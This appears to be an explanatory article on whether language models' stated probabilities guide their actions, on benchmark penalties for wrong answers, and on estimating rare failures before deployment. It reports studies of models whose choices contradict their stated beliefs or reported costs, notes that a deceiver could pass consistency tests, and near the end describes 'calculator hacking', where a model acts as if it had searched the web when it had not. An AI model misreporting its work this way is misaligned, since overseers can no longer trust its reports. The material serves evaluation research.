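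Small shifts can still matter when an estimate is close to a threshold. Suppose a patient at the clinic has a 3% chance of a heart attack and tells the assistant it's probably indigestion. If the assistant's estimate shifted as much as Llama 3.2 3B's did on average, it would fall to 1.8%, and the clinic would send the patient home. With Claude Haiku 4.5's average shift, it would fall only to 2.6%, and the patient would still go to hospital.

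## From a model's stated probability to its action

In the clinic examples, the assistant gives a probability and the clinic compares it with a 2% threshold. But people increasingly let a model choose the action too. Suppose the assistant correctly gives a patient a 3% chance of a heart attack but advises sending the patient home. It may treat a missed heart attack as less serious than the clinic does, or the 3% may be a number it gives when asked that has no influence on its advice. Better calibration wouldn't help in either case, because the 3% is already right.

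One patient isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, so researchers collect a model's probabilities and actions over many cases and check whether they are consistent with each other.

### What a stated belief has to explain

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* sets out two conditions that a stated probability must meet to explain a model's choices. The researchers ask for the probability and the action in separate conversations, so that neither answer can influence the other, and then compare both with the true outcome.

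One condition, *sufficiency*, is that the action should tell an observer who already knows the stated probability nothing more about the outcome. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 10% chance of being ill and treats half of them. If the 10% reflects all the model's information, illness should be equally common in both halves. If 16 of the 100 treated patients are ill but 4 of the 100 untreated patients are, the model's choices depend on something that its stated probability leaves out.

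The stated probabilities of 10% in this example are perfectly calibrated, since 20 of the 200 patients are ill. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed case as 19, the threshold for treatment is 5%. Someone who acted on the 10% would therefore treat everyone, causing 180 units of harm through false alarms. The model's own choices cause 84 units through false alarms and 76 through missed cases, or 160 in all. An evaluator who looked only at the stated probabilities would overestimate the harm from the model's choices by 20 units.

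The other condition is *monotonicity*, which means that the model's choices shift in one direction as its stated probability rises. If the only options are to treat or not, the model should treat at least as often at 20% as at 10%. With a third option, such as deferring to a doctor, the share of deferrals can rise and then fall, but the mix of actions should still shift towards those that do relatively better when the patient is ill.

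An evaluator can test both conditions without knowing how bad each mistake would be, and the model doesn't have to choose perfectly. The researchers prove that if both conditions hold, the model behaves indistinguishably from an agent that holds the stated belief and tends to pick better actions, with some randomness. Sufficiency alone isn't enough, because a model that gave random probabilities and took random actions would satisfy it. Meeting both conditions doesn't prove that a model holds the belief, since a sophisticated enough deceiver could meet them too.

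### Four models and four medical tasks

The researchers tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on diagnosing heart disease, diabetes, and the conditions behind fever and crying in young children. For each patient, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

All 16 pairings of model and task failed the sufficiency test. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't help, which is consistent with the example above, where the probabilities were already calibrated.

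To see how large the failures were, the researchers trained a program to predict whether each patient was ill, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the action together. Adding the action reduced the prediction error by an average of 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama. The improvement was statistically clear in only eight of the 16 pairings. So the stronger models' actions carried some information about illness that their stated probabilities left out, but usually not much.

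Results on monotonicity were better. In nine pairings, choices clearly moved in the expected direction as the stated probability changed. In six more, the data were consistent with choices that moved in that direction or stayed the same. Only Llama on the fever task clearly failed.

Some of the sufficiency failures may occur because the model states its probability and chooses its action in separate conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five passages of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case came from which passage it had written. So a model might mention a warning sign in the conversation where it chooses an action but not in the one where it states a probability. The action would then carry information that the stated probability lacks, even if it perfectly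 fitted the probability the model would have stated in the same conversation.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* also tested the models for coherence. It used the averaging rule behind the martingale tests, with one more fact about the patient, such as age, as the new evidence. The models usually broke this rule by much more than a statistical program trained on the true probabilities did. Models that did well on the tests of action didn't necessarily do well on this one, so coherence tests can't replace checking whether a model's probabilities guide its actions.

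### The same threshold in three wordings

Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a survey experiment would give the higher average result. Three of the prompts asked how likely this was, and one asked for a plain decision. The other 12 expressed thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3% in each of the three equivalent wordings described earlier: as an explicit threshold, as how bad each of the two mistakes would be, and as a bet.

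Smolin and Wilder looked for a single number per case that would explain all of a model's answers, rather than treating any one answer as the model's belief. They tested this by hiding either the decisions or the probability answers and predicting them from the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions correctly ordered between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases. When the best models were simply asked for a probability, their answers had over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined. Weaker models' stated probabilities were much less predictive.

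The decisions also reveal a model's *effective threshold*, the probability at which it is equally likely to act or not. In weaker models, this threshold depended on the wording, and was often higher for accepting a bet than for the equivalent action described another way. Smolin and Wilder plot the thresholds of three models. Those of the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, were closest to the instructed thresholds and changed little with the wording.

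A threshold that is too high does the same harm as probabilities that are too low. Suppose a user tells a model to act above 5%, but when the choice is worded as a bet, the model acts only above 15%. With the same costs as before, it loses an average of 1 unit per patient with a 10% risk, even if it estimates that risk exactly.

### When the stakes change but the choices don't

A model that uses its probabilities well should become more cautious when mistakes have worse consequences. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with exam questions. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost the number of points stated in the prompt, and declining to answer earned nothing. With a penalty of 10 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure, and with a penalty of 100, only if it is at least 99% sure.

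The models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence barely changed. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then made the decisions for the models, by applying the correct threshold to each stated confidence. These are the average scores for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, with penalties of 10 or more. (The scores are scaled to make different penalties comparable, and a model that never answered would score zero.)

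| Model | Model decides whether to answer | Threshold applied to its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-Next with reasoning | −0.790 | −0.369 |

GPT-5 nano's confidence was good enough to avoid nearly all of its losses, but the model didn't act on it. Qwen3-Next was so overconfident that many of its wrong answers passed even the correct threshold.

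Wang and colleagues also calculated each model's *regret*, the expected score it gave up according to its own stated confidence. Qwen3-Next had the lowest regret of all ten models, although five of the others scored better. Judged by its stated confidence, it made the right choice only about half the time. But that confidence averaged 94%, so when the model should have declined, its confidence was on average only a few points below the threshold, which kept its regret low. Low regret can therefore result from overconfidence. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) makes the related point that a model can act consistently with its beliefs and still be badly miscalibrated.

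Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, reached a different conclusion about how models use their confidence. They offered models a series of coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that each model could do about half of them. All the models overestimated their chances of success, but their decisions to accept or decline were roughly consistent with the chances they stated. Overconfidence was the main cause of the losses in this experiment.

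The two findings may be compatible. Barkan and colleagues kept the stakes the same, so a model that always acted above some fixed level of confidence would have seemed reasonable. The same model would do badly when the penalty rose to 100. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, too, most choices fitted the models' stated confidence when penalties were low. An evaluator who never changes the stakes could easily miss that a model uses the same threshold whatever the penalty.

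### Betting against a stated forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found a more basic mismatch between models' stated probabilities and their bets. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about future events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus, then asked them to bet at the odds implied by the site's forecasts. A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet on it if the odds imply 50%. Each model bet on the side favoured by its stated probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the opposite side.

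The mismatch wasn't due to the task being too hard, since every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side when the event was the toss of a fair coin. Seeing the market price doesn't fully explain it either. A forecaster who says 70% and then sees a price of 50% has good reason to move towards 50%, but that should make the bet smaller, not reverse it.

The models mostly bet on the same side whether the prompt told them to maximise money or the logarithm of money, which Kelly's rule maximises. Something fairly stable seems to have guided the bets, but it wasn't the stated probability.

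In another experiment, the models could look up trivia answers with a search tool that the prompt described as reliable. They tended to search more when their confidence was lower, but the link was weak, and some models showed practically none.

Better-calibrated models weren't much more consistent. Across all of Pal and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between calibration and consistency averaged only 0.17. This figure is very rough because it comes from only seven models, but it gives evaluators no reason to assume that a well-calibrated model will act sensibly. These models are also much older than GPT-5.6 Terra, so the mismatch may now be smaller in the best models.

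### Information that doesn't reach the action

A stated probability may also leave out things a model has already worked out. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play games that required them to infer something hidden, such as an opponent's strategy. The researchers trained simple formulas to predict the hidden fact from the numbers inside the model just before it chose an action. In four of five comparisons, these predictions were more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked.

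In one game, the model chose between two actions over many rounds against an opponent who chose at random with fixed odds. Choosing the best reply to the decoded strategy would have scored higher than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play. One reason was a bias towards the letter A. Models often chose the best action with a probability of over 90% when it was labelled A, but much less reliably when it was labelled B.

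The result shows that the models failed to use information available to them, but it does not show that they knew the right answer and ignored it. The opponent's strategy in this game is little more than how often the opponent has played each action so far, and the researchers found that a simple formula could estimate it almost as well from the history in the prompt. The prompt also told the models to reply with a single letter, so the finding may not apply to models that reason at length first.

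Sobotka and colleagues also put the decoded beliefs into the prompt, which changed the models' choices a good deal but didn't reliably increase their payoffs. A newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, made nearly full use of its stated beliefs when there were two actions, but not when there were three.

### Inferring a model's costs from its choices

The statin guideline's threshold implied a ratio of benefit to harm. Similarly, an evaluator who knows a model's probabilities can infer from its choices how much weight they give to each kind of error.

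In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for the same four models and four medical tasks as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They used the model's stated probability to calculate the expected costs of diagnosing the illness and of ruling it out, and added a fixed cost for deferring.

They assumed that a model chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(−expected loss), so actions with lower expected loss are more likely. They then found the losses that made the model's actual choices most likely. The useful results are the ratios between these losses, such as the loss from a missed case divided by the loss from a false alarm.

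They also asked the models to state these costs directly. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's stated probabilities, implied the action the model had chosen.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |

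The researchers had fitted the inferred costs to these same choices, which gave those costs an advantage. Even so, the reported costs did badly. Those from GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its choices less often than picking one of the three actions at random would have. All the models tended to exaggerate how much more weight they gave to a missed case than to a false alarm. A hospital that asked a model how it weighs the two mistakes could therefore get an answer that has little to do with the model's decisions.

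The costs also changed with the prompt. In some tasks, models deferred almost every time, as if deferring cost almost nothing. They became more decisive when the prompt included a probability, even if the model itself had given that probability in an earlier conversation and so could have produced it without help.

Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its implied ratio toward the target, but the ratio often fell short or overshot. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to end up close to the target, and DeepSeek R1 was the most likely to move away from it.

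### Is a bad decision due to a bad belief?

When a model makes a harmful choice, a developer will want to know whether to fix its probabilities or how it weighs mistakes. Sometimes fixing only one doesn't help. Suppose the right threshold for acting is 5% and a patient's true risk is 8%, but the model says 3% and acts only above 20%. The model should act, but it still won't if the developer corrects only its estimate (8% is below 20%) or only its threshold (3% is below 5%).

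| Stated probability | Effective threshold | Does the model act? | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20% | No | 0.6 |
| 8% (corrected) | 20% | No | 0.6 |
| 3% | 5% (corrected) | No | 0.6 |
| 8% (corrected) | 5% (corrected) | Yes | 0 |

A developer who fixed only the probability or only the threshold would see no benefit and might conclude that the error they fixed hadn't mattered. There is no correct way to divide the 0.6 between the two errors.

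Two faults can also cancel out. Suppose a model overstates its chance of success at every coding job by 20 points, but accepts only jobs where it estimates that chance at above 70%. It then accepts exactly the jobs where its true chance is above 50%, which is the best policy when success pays $1 and failure costs $1. Correcting its probabilities but keeping the 70% cutoff would improve its calibration but reduce its profits, because it would start turning down jobs with a true chance between 50% and 70%.

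Something similar seems to have happened in Barkan and colleagues' experiment. After several failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was still very overconfident and no better at telling which jobs it could do. But it had become much more cautious about accepting them, and its profits rose.

Yamin and colleagues tested whether an evaluator can predict the benefit of each repair separately. For costs, they calculated how much the loss would fall if a model kept its stated probabilities but made the best choices under the costs in the prompt. They compared this with the actual fall when they gave the model those costs. The correlation was 0.56, so the calculation was useful but imperfect. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the costs implied by the model's choices after the prompt, which suggests that most of the prediction error came from models not fully adopting the costs they were given.

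For beliefs, they calculated how much the loss would fall if a model had the true probabilities but kept the costs implied by its earlier choices. They then put the true probabilities in the prompt and measured the actual change in loss. This time the correlation between the predicted and measured improvements was −0.26, so the true probabilities, if anything, helped less in the cases where they should have helped most.

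The reason seems to be that the prompt changed more than the model's beliefs. Given a probability, the models acted as if deferring had become more costly relative to a wrong diagnosis. When Yamin and colleagues allowed for the new costs as well as the new probabilities, the correlation rose to 0.75. (This figure and the 0.91 are less impressive than they look, because the researchers inferred the new costs from the same decisions whose losses they were predicting.)

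This is a problem for any calculation of decision loss that replaces a model's stated probability with the true one and changes nothing else. The calculation is sound when a clinic applies its own fixed threshold to the model's probability. When the model also chooses the action, correcting the probability may move the threshold too. To find the loss from a wrong belief in that case, an evaluator has to give the model the right probability and measure the losses from what it then does. Training a model to be better calibrated might not shift its threshold the way a prompt does, but Yamin and colleagues didn't test this.

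A developer can avoid much of the difficulty by asking the model only for a probability and letting ordinary software apply the threshold, as Wang and colleagues did. The user then sets the loss for each outcome, and the wording of the decision no longer matters. But the software can't use any information the model leaves out of its stated probability. In the example of the 200 patients, a program that applied the 5% threshold to the stated 10% would treat them all and lose 20 units more than the model did when it made the decisions itself.

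## Benchmarks that put a price on wrong answers

Someone has to decide how bad each mistake is before software can apply a threshold. Most tests of language models don't include that judgment. They give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know".

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a test question that asks for a stranger's birthday. A model that guesses a date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while one that admits it doesn't know gets none. On 3,650 such questions, the guesser would get about ten right and 3,640 wrong, and would rank above a model that made no errors because it abstained every time.

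Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep stating falsehoods with confidence partly because developers tune them to do well on popular tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth has a model grade each reply from 1 to 10, and its instructions could lead that model to grade "I don't know" lower than a fair reply containing false statements. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

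### A penalty that sets the threshold

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question and score the answer to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score from answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is above t, so answering improves the expected score only then. This is the same threshold rule as before: a wrong answer is a false alarm that loses t/(1 − t), and withholding a right answer is a missed case that loses 1.

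| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% likely to be right | If 80% likely | If 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The 2025 paper lists the penalty at 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3. The top row is ordinary accuracy scoring, under which even a wild guess is worth making.

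Exams for people have long had penalties like these, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues' main addition is to tell the model the penalty. If the penalty is secret, a model that answers whenever it is 50% sure will do well on one test and badly on another. A model that is told the penalty can adjust how sure it must be before answering, so one model could be the best at every threshold. They would add the penalties to the instructions of tests that developers already care about, because a new test of false statements might get little attention.

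They accept that penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but think this is impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. They think the thresholds can be somewhat arbitrary, or even random. A test like this therefore measures whether a model can respond to a given penalty, but doesn't establish how large the penalty should be.

### A small penalty can reverse a ranking

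Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Score per 100 questions with a penalty of 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer reverses the order, and that penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of only 8%. The accuracy ranking therefore suits only people who would want an answer even if it were more than 90% likely to be wrong.

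GPT-5-mini was no less accurate than o4-mini when the prompt told both models to make their best guess. It got 21.8% right, and o4-mini got 20.2%. According to Kalai and colleagues' figures, guessing gave GPT-5-mini six more right answers per 100 questions and about 56 more wrong ones, so most of the answers it had held back would have been wrong.

They also tested four larger models in February 2026, first without mentioning a penalty and then with the scoring rule in the prompt. These are the scores per 100 questions:

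| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 7 | 14 |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last on accuracy but second when wrong answers carry a hidden penalty, because it declined about a third of the questions. When the prompt states the penalty, it ranks last again because GPT-5 and Grok 4 improve much more. Kalai and colleagues warn that this wasn't a controlled comparison between models. Someone choosing a model would still want to know which of these scores applies to their own use, and Kalai and colleagues note that users rarely tell a model how sure it should be.

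With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero even when they were told the rule, so each would have done better by never answering. They usually abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores. The models in the earlier exam experiment, by contrast, answered almost everything whatever the penalty.

The same study shows how accuracy scoring can lead developers to reject a useful repair. Each model answered twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Without a stated rule, this repair cut Grok 4's accuracy from 49% to 36%, but raised its score from 2 to 21 when wrong answers carried a penalty of 1. The other three models also lost accuracy and gained on the penalised score.

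Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) penalize wrong answers in a public ranking of models, *AA-Omniscience*. Their company, Artificial Analysis, asks models 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, and tells them to answer only if they are confident. The company chose the penalty, which is one point for each wrong answer. The table uses the published rates for four models at the test's launch in November 2025. The last column applies a higher penalty and assumes the models would have given the same answers.

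| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 49% | −10 | −109 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | about 0 | −78 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 5 | −58 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | −6 | −50 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate of the 36 models, but Claude 4.1 Opus came first on the company's index. With a penalty of 3, the best of these four would be Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered less than half as many questions correctly as the others. With a penalty of 1, a model that refused every question would have come fourth of the 36. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the table is more useful for showing how much the rankings depend on the penalty than for choosing a model.

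### How well models know their limits

Stating a penalty helps only if a model can estimate roughly how likely it is to be right. In their July 2026 test of 15 models, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, but named Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated. This is weak evidence that accuracy and calibration differ, because both models had the same Brier score, 0.103, which was the study's measure of calibration.

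A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini, but had nearly the same Brier score, 0.105. With 70.5% confidence in every answer, the volunteer would have scored 0.208, so knowing which answers to doubt improved the score by 0.103. For Gemini, the same calculation gives an improvement of only 0.040.

The benchmark also penalizes refusals by counting each one as a random guess with 25% confidence. Some OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models refused to quote from well-known books, mostly on copyright grounds. Their scores partly reflect that policy, which is unrelated to how well they judge their own knowledge.

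*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, May 2026) reports results for 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tasks but underconfident on the easiest ones.

To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached, and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the true probability. For guesses within one year, the models stated an average of 34.2% when the true figure was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5% when the true figure was 92.0%.

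If we treat these averages as single cases, neither error crosses the 50% threshold set by a penalty of 1, so a benchmark with only that penalty would miss both. With a threshold of 25%, the model would attempt hard questions it should skip, and with a threshold of 90%, it would skip easy ones it should answer.

People show the same pattern, perhaps because confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy and changes too little with difficulty. The five models sold as reasoning models did much better at this task than the other six. Their expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others, and their stated confidence followed the true probability much more closely.

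### Training that rewards only right answers

Accuracy scoring also appears inside training. In reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, a model typically earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, reported in January how this affects confidence. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on the right answers, using three small Qwen3 models. These are the results for common-sense questions:

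| Model and training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model, before training | 67.5% | 0.299 |
| Smallest, supervised fine-tuning | 68.6% | 0.074 |
| Smallest, reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 0.244 |
| Largest model, before training | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| Largest, supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| Largest, reinforcement learning | 83.8% | 0.148 |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy more, but left the models overconfident. The smallest model already gave most answers a confidence close to 100% before this training, so the training didn't create the problem. The slight fall in ECE came mainly from the higher accuracy.

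Yaldiz and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model gave to the final word or letter of its answer. The model has already reasoned its way to an answer by that point, so it gives that word or letter a probability close to 1. They sampled 64 responses to each question and concluded that none were calibrated well enough for reinforcement learning to reward. When they changed the training to adjust the final probability directly, the models kept their accuracy and their expected calibration error fell by up to nine percentage points.

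Suppose a user accepts only answers with over 90% confidence and loses 9 points for each wrong one. If the smallest model after reinforcement learning is nearly always that confident, the user accepts almost everything and loses about 163 points per 100 questions. The training made the model more accurate, but the user would still score higher by ignoring its answers.

This finding may not apply to the confidence a model states when asked. Companies generally train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, yet these models were better calibrated than the others in Michael and colleagues' test, which used stated confidence.

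### Grading errors by harm

A fixed penalty treats a wrong date and an invented court ruling as equally bad. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) graded answers from 21 open-weight models to 10,000 questions on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Models with the same accuracy differed considerably in how quickly errors became rarer as severity increased, which the paper measures with a slope borrowed from earthquake research. A model with 100 errors of severity 1 or more would have one error of severity 3 or more if its slope were 1, and ten if its slope were 0.5. Error rates explained only about a third of the variation in slope between models, so a ranking by accuracy can miss large differences in severity.

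In medicine, clinicians often set the grades. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 29 board-certified physicians made 12,747 judgements about whether possible actions in 100 clinical cases, and in 1,000 variations on them, would do good or harm. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), the study found that models that do well on tests of medical knowledge can still give advice that could cause severe harm. A ranking by knowledge may therefore be a poor guide to safety, though that finding alone doesn't show how far a model would move in a ranking by safety.

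In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used a World Health Organization scale to rate the harm, from none to death, that 259 wrong next steps in treatment could cause. Ratings like these rank mistakes by severity but don't establish how many moderate injuries are as bad as one death. An evaluator would have to decide that before calculating an average loss.

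Using models as judges is cheaper, but the weight given to each error then depends on the judges. *No-Harm-Jury* had a panel of models grade one model's medical answers. The panel flagged 13.4% of answers about clinical cases as critical, compared with 2.9% of answers to PubMedQA questions. One judge's scores for social harm were about twice the panel's average, and another's for informational harm were less than half of it, so replacing a judge could change the result. *No-Harm-Jury* didn't measure accuracy and tested only one model, so it couldn't compare rankings.

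Doctors can also do harm by leaving something out. Most penalty schemes score "I don't know" as zero, but a patient who gets no useful advice may come to harm. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omissions separately from harm from wrong advice. All six models it tested caused some omission harm. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for wrong advice and 1.13 for omissions, while Mistral Large averaged 0.61 and 0.86. GPT-5.2 is safer if both kinds of harm count equally, but Mistral Large is safer if omissions count more than about 1.9 times as much as wrong advice. Claude Opus had the lowest omission harm, at 0.79, but a Claude Opus model also did the grading, so that result needs to be checked by other judges.

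Some evaluators also weight harm by how many people use a model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) combines failure rates in mental-health conversations with estimates of user numbers and of how common and severe each problem is. For conversations about suicide attempts, the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers chose the estimates themselves and stress that the result doesn't measure observed harm. A model with more users also gets a higher total even if its answers are equally good, so the result doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol is 14 times as dangerous to a given user. The total would help a regulator decide which model to examine first, but a person choosing between the two should leave out the number of users.

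### Returns from betting

Forecasting tests can use market prices to set the cost of a wrong answer. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes Prophet Arena, which turns models' forecasts into bets at prediction-market prices and reports the return alongside Brier scores and ECE. The models' ranking depended on the measure. Brier scores were all between 0.18 and 0.22, about as good as the market's. GPT-5 had the best return but still lost money, and most models returned less than 90p per £1 bet.

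In a test like this, the decision threshold is the market price, which traders set. The researchers decide how much to stake, which can matter just as much. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) compares several staking rules, including a fixed stake whenever the forecast differs from the price, a stake proportional to the difference, and Kelly's rule.

Suppose a ticket that pays £1 if an event happens costs 60p, the true chance is 65%, and a model estimates it at 99%. A bettor who stakes a fixed £1 makes an average profit of 8p, because the ticket is underpriced, as the model's estimate implies. A bettor who applies Kelly's rule to the 99% estimate stakes 97.5% of their wealth and has a 35% chance of losing that stake. An evaluator could therefore call the same overconfidence harmless or ruinous, depending on the staking rule.

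### What the prices leave out

Most penalty-based tests still deduct the same number of points for every wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the weight limit of a lift. Suppose one model makes ten mistakes about acronyms, and another makes nine about acronyms and one about a lift. Both lose the same number of points under any fixed penalty. If the mistake about the lift is 1,000 times as harmful as one about an acronym, the second model does about 100 times as much harm.

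Short questions also don't reveal a problem with longer replies. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* that if a reply contains four claims and has 70% confidence overall, a reader can't tell which claim to check. They gave each claim its own confidence score. For GPT-4o, this worked very well on trivia but badly on questions built around common misconceptions, where the model was confident and wrong. On those questions, a reader would need evidence from outside the model.

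Few of these tests measure what people do with an answer. *First, do NOHARM* goes further than most because it includes a randomised study of physicians working with AI. The other clinical tests grade only the advice, so they measure potential harm. Suppose one model gives dangerous advice in 10% of cases, but doctors catch 95% of it because the danger is obvious. Another model gives dangerous advice in 3% of cases, but doctors catch only half of it because the danger is subtle. The first model would harm 5 patients in every 1,000 and the second 15, but a benchmark that graded only the advice would rate the second as much safer.

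## Rare outcomes, uncertain costs and shared errors

A few thousand patients would be enough to tell a harm rate of 0.5% from one of 1.5%. Many failures developers fear most are much rarer than that. People may also disagree about how bad a failure would be, and thousands of copies of a model may fail together.

### Three thousand trials without a mistake

Suppose an AI agent clears old files from a company's shared drive and can ask before deleting one. Asking about a file that nobody needs loses 1 unit, and deleting one that somebody needs loses 1,000. The agent should therefore ask whenever the chance that someone needs the file is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

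Can the company let the agent delete files without asking? It can run trials on files whose status it already knows. If the agent makes a mistake in a fraction r of cases, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a mistake is

(1 − r)ⁿ

An agent with an error rate r of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a mistake. About 3,000 trials without a mistake therefore rule out an error rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence. In general, the number of trials needed is about 3/r. If the agent makes one mistake, the number needed for the 0.1% limit rises from 3,000 to about 4,700. Even an agent with an error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would complete 3,000 trials without a mistake only 22% of the time.

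Errors on this scale barely change average calibration scores. Suppose the agent puts the chance that someone needs a file at 0.05% when it is really 0.5%. The expected calibration error is 0.0045 and the excess Brier score is 0.00002, both of which look excellent. But the agent deletes the files without asking, and the decision loss is about 4,000 units per 1,000 files.

Developers can get more trials by reusing real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI removes identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then counts the replies that show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, OpenAI repeats the count on real replies.

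Across three GPT-5-series releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That mostly shows that the method can tell common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was about as accurate overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but it did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

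The largest miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. A developer willing to accept up to 10 per 100,000 would have wrongly judged the rate acceptable. Williams and colleagues mainly blame differences between the test set-up and the real one.

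Even this method is likely to miss the rarest failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million. In a service with a billion conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times daily.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test with no failures still contains information, because some prompts come closer to causing a failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close a prompt comes by its *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They extrapolate from the ten highest values in a test to the much larger number of prompts in real use.

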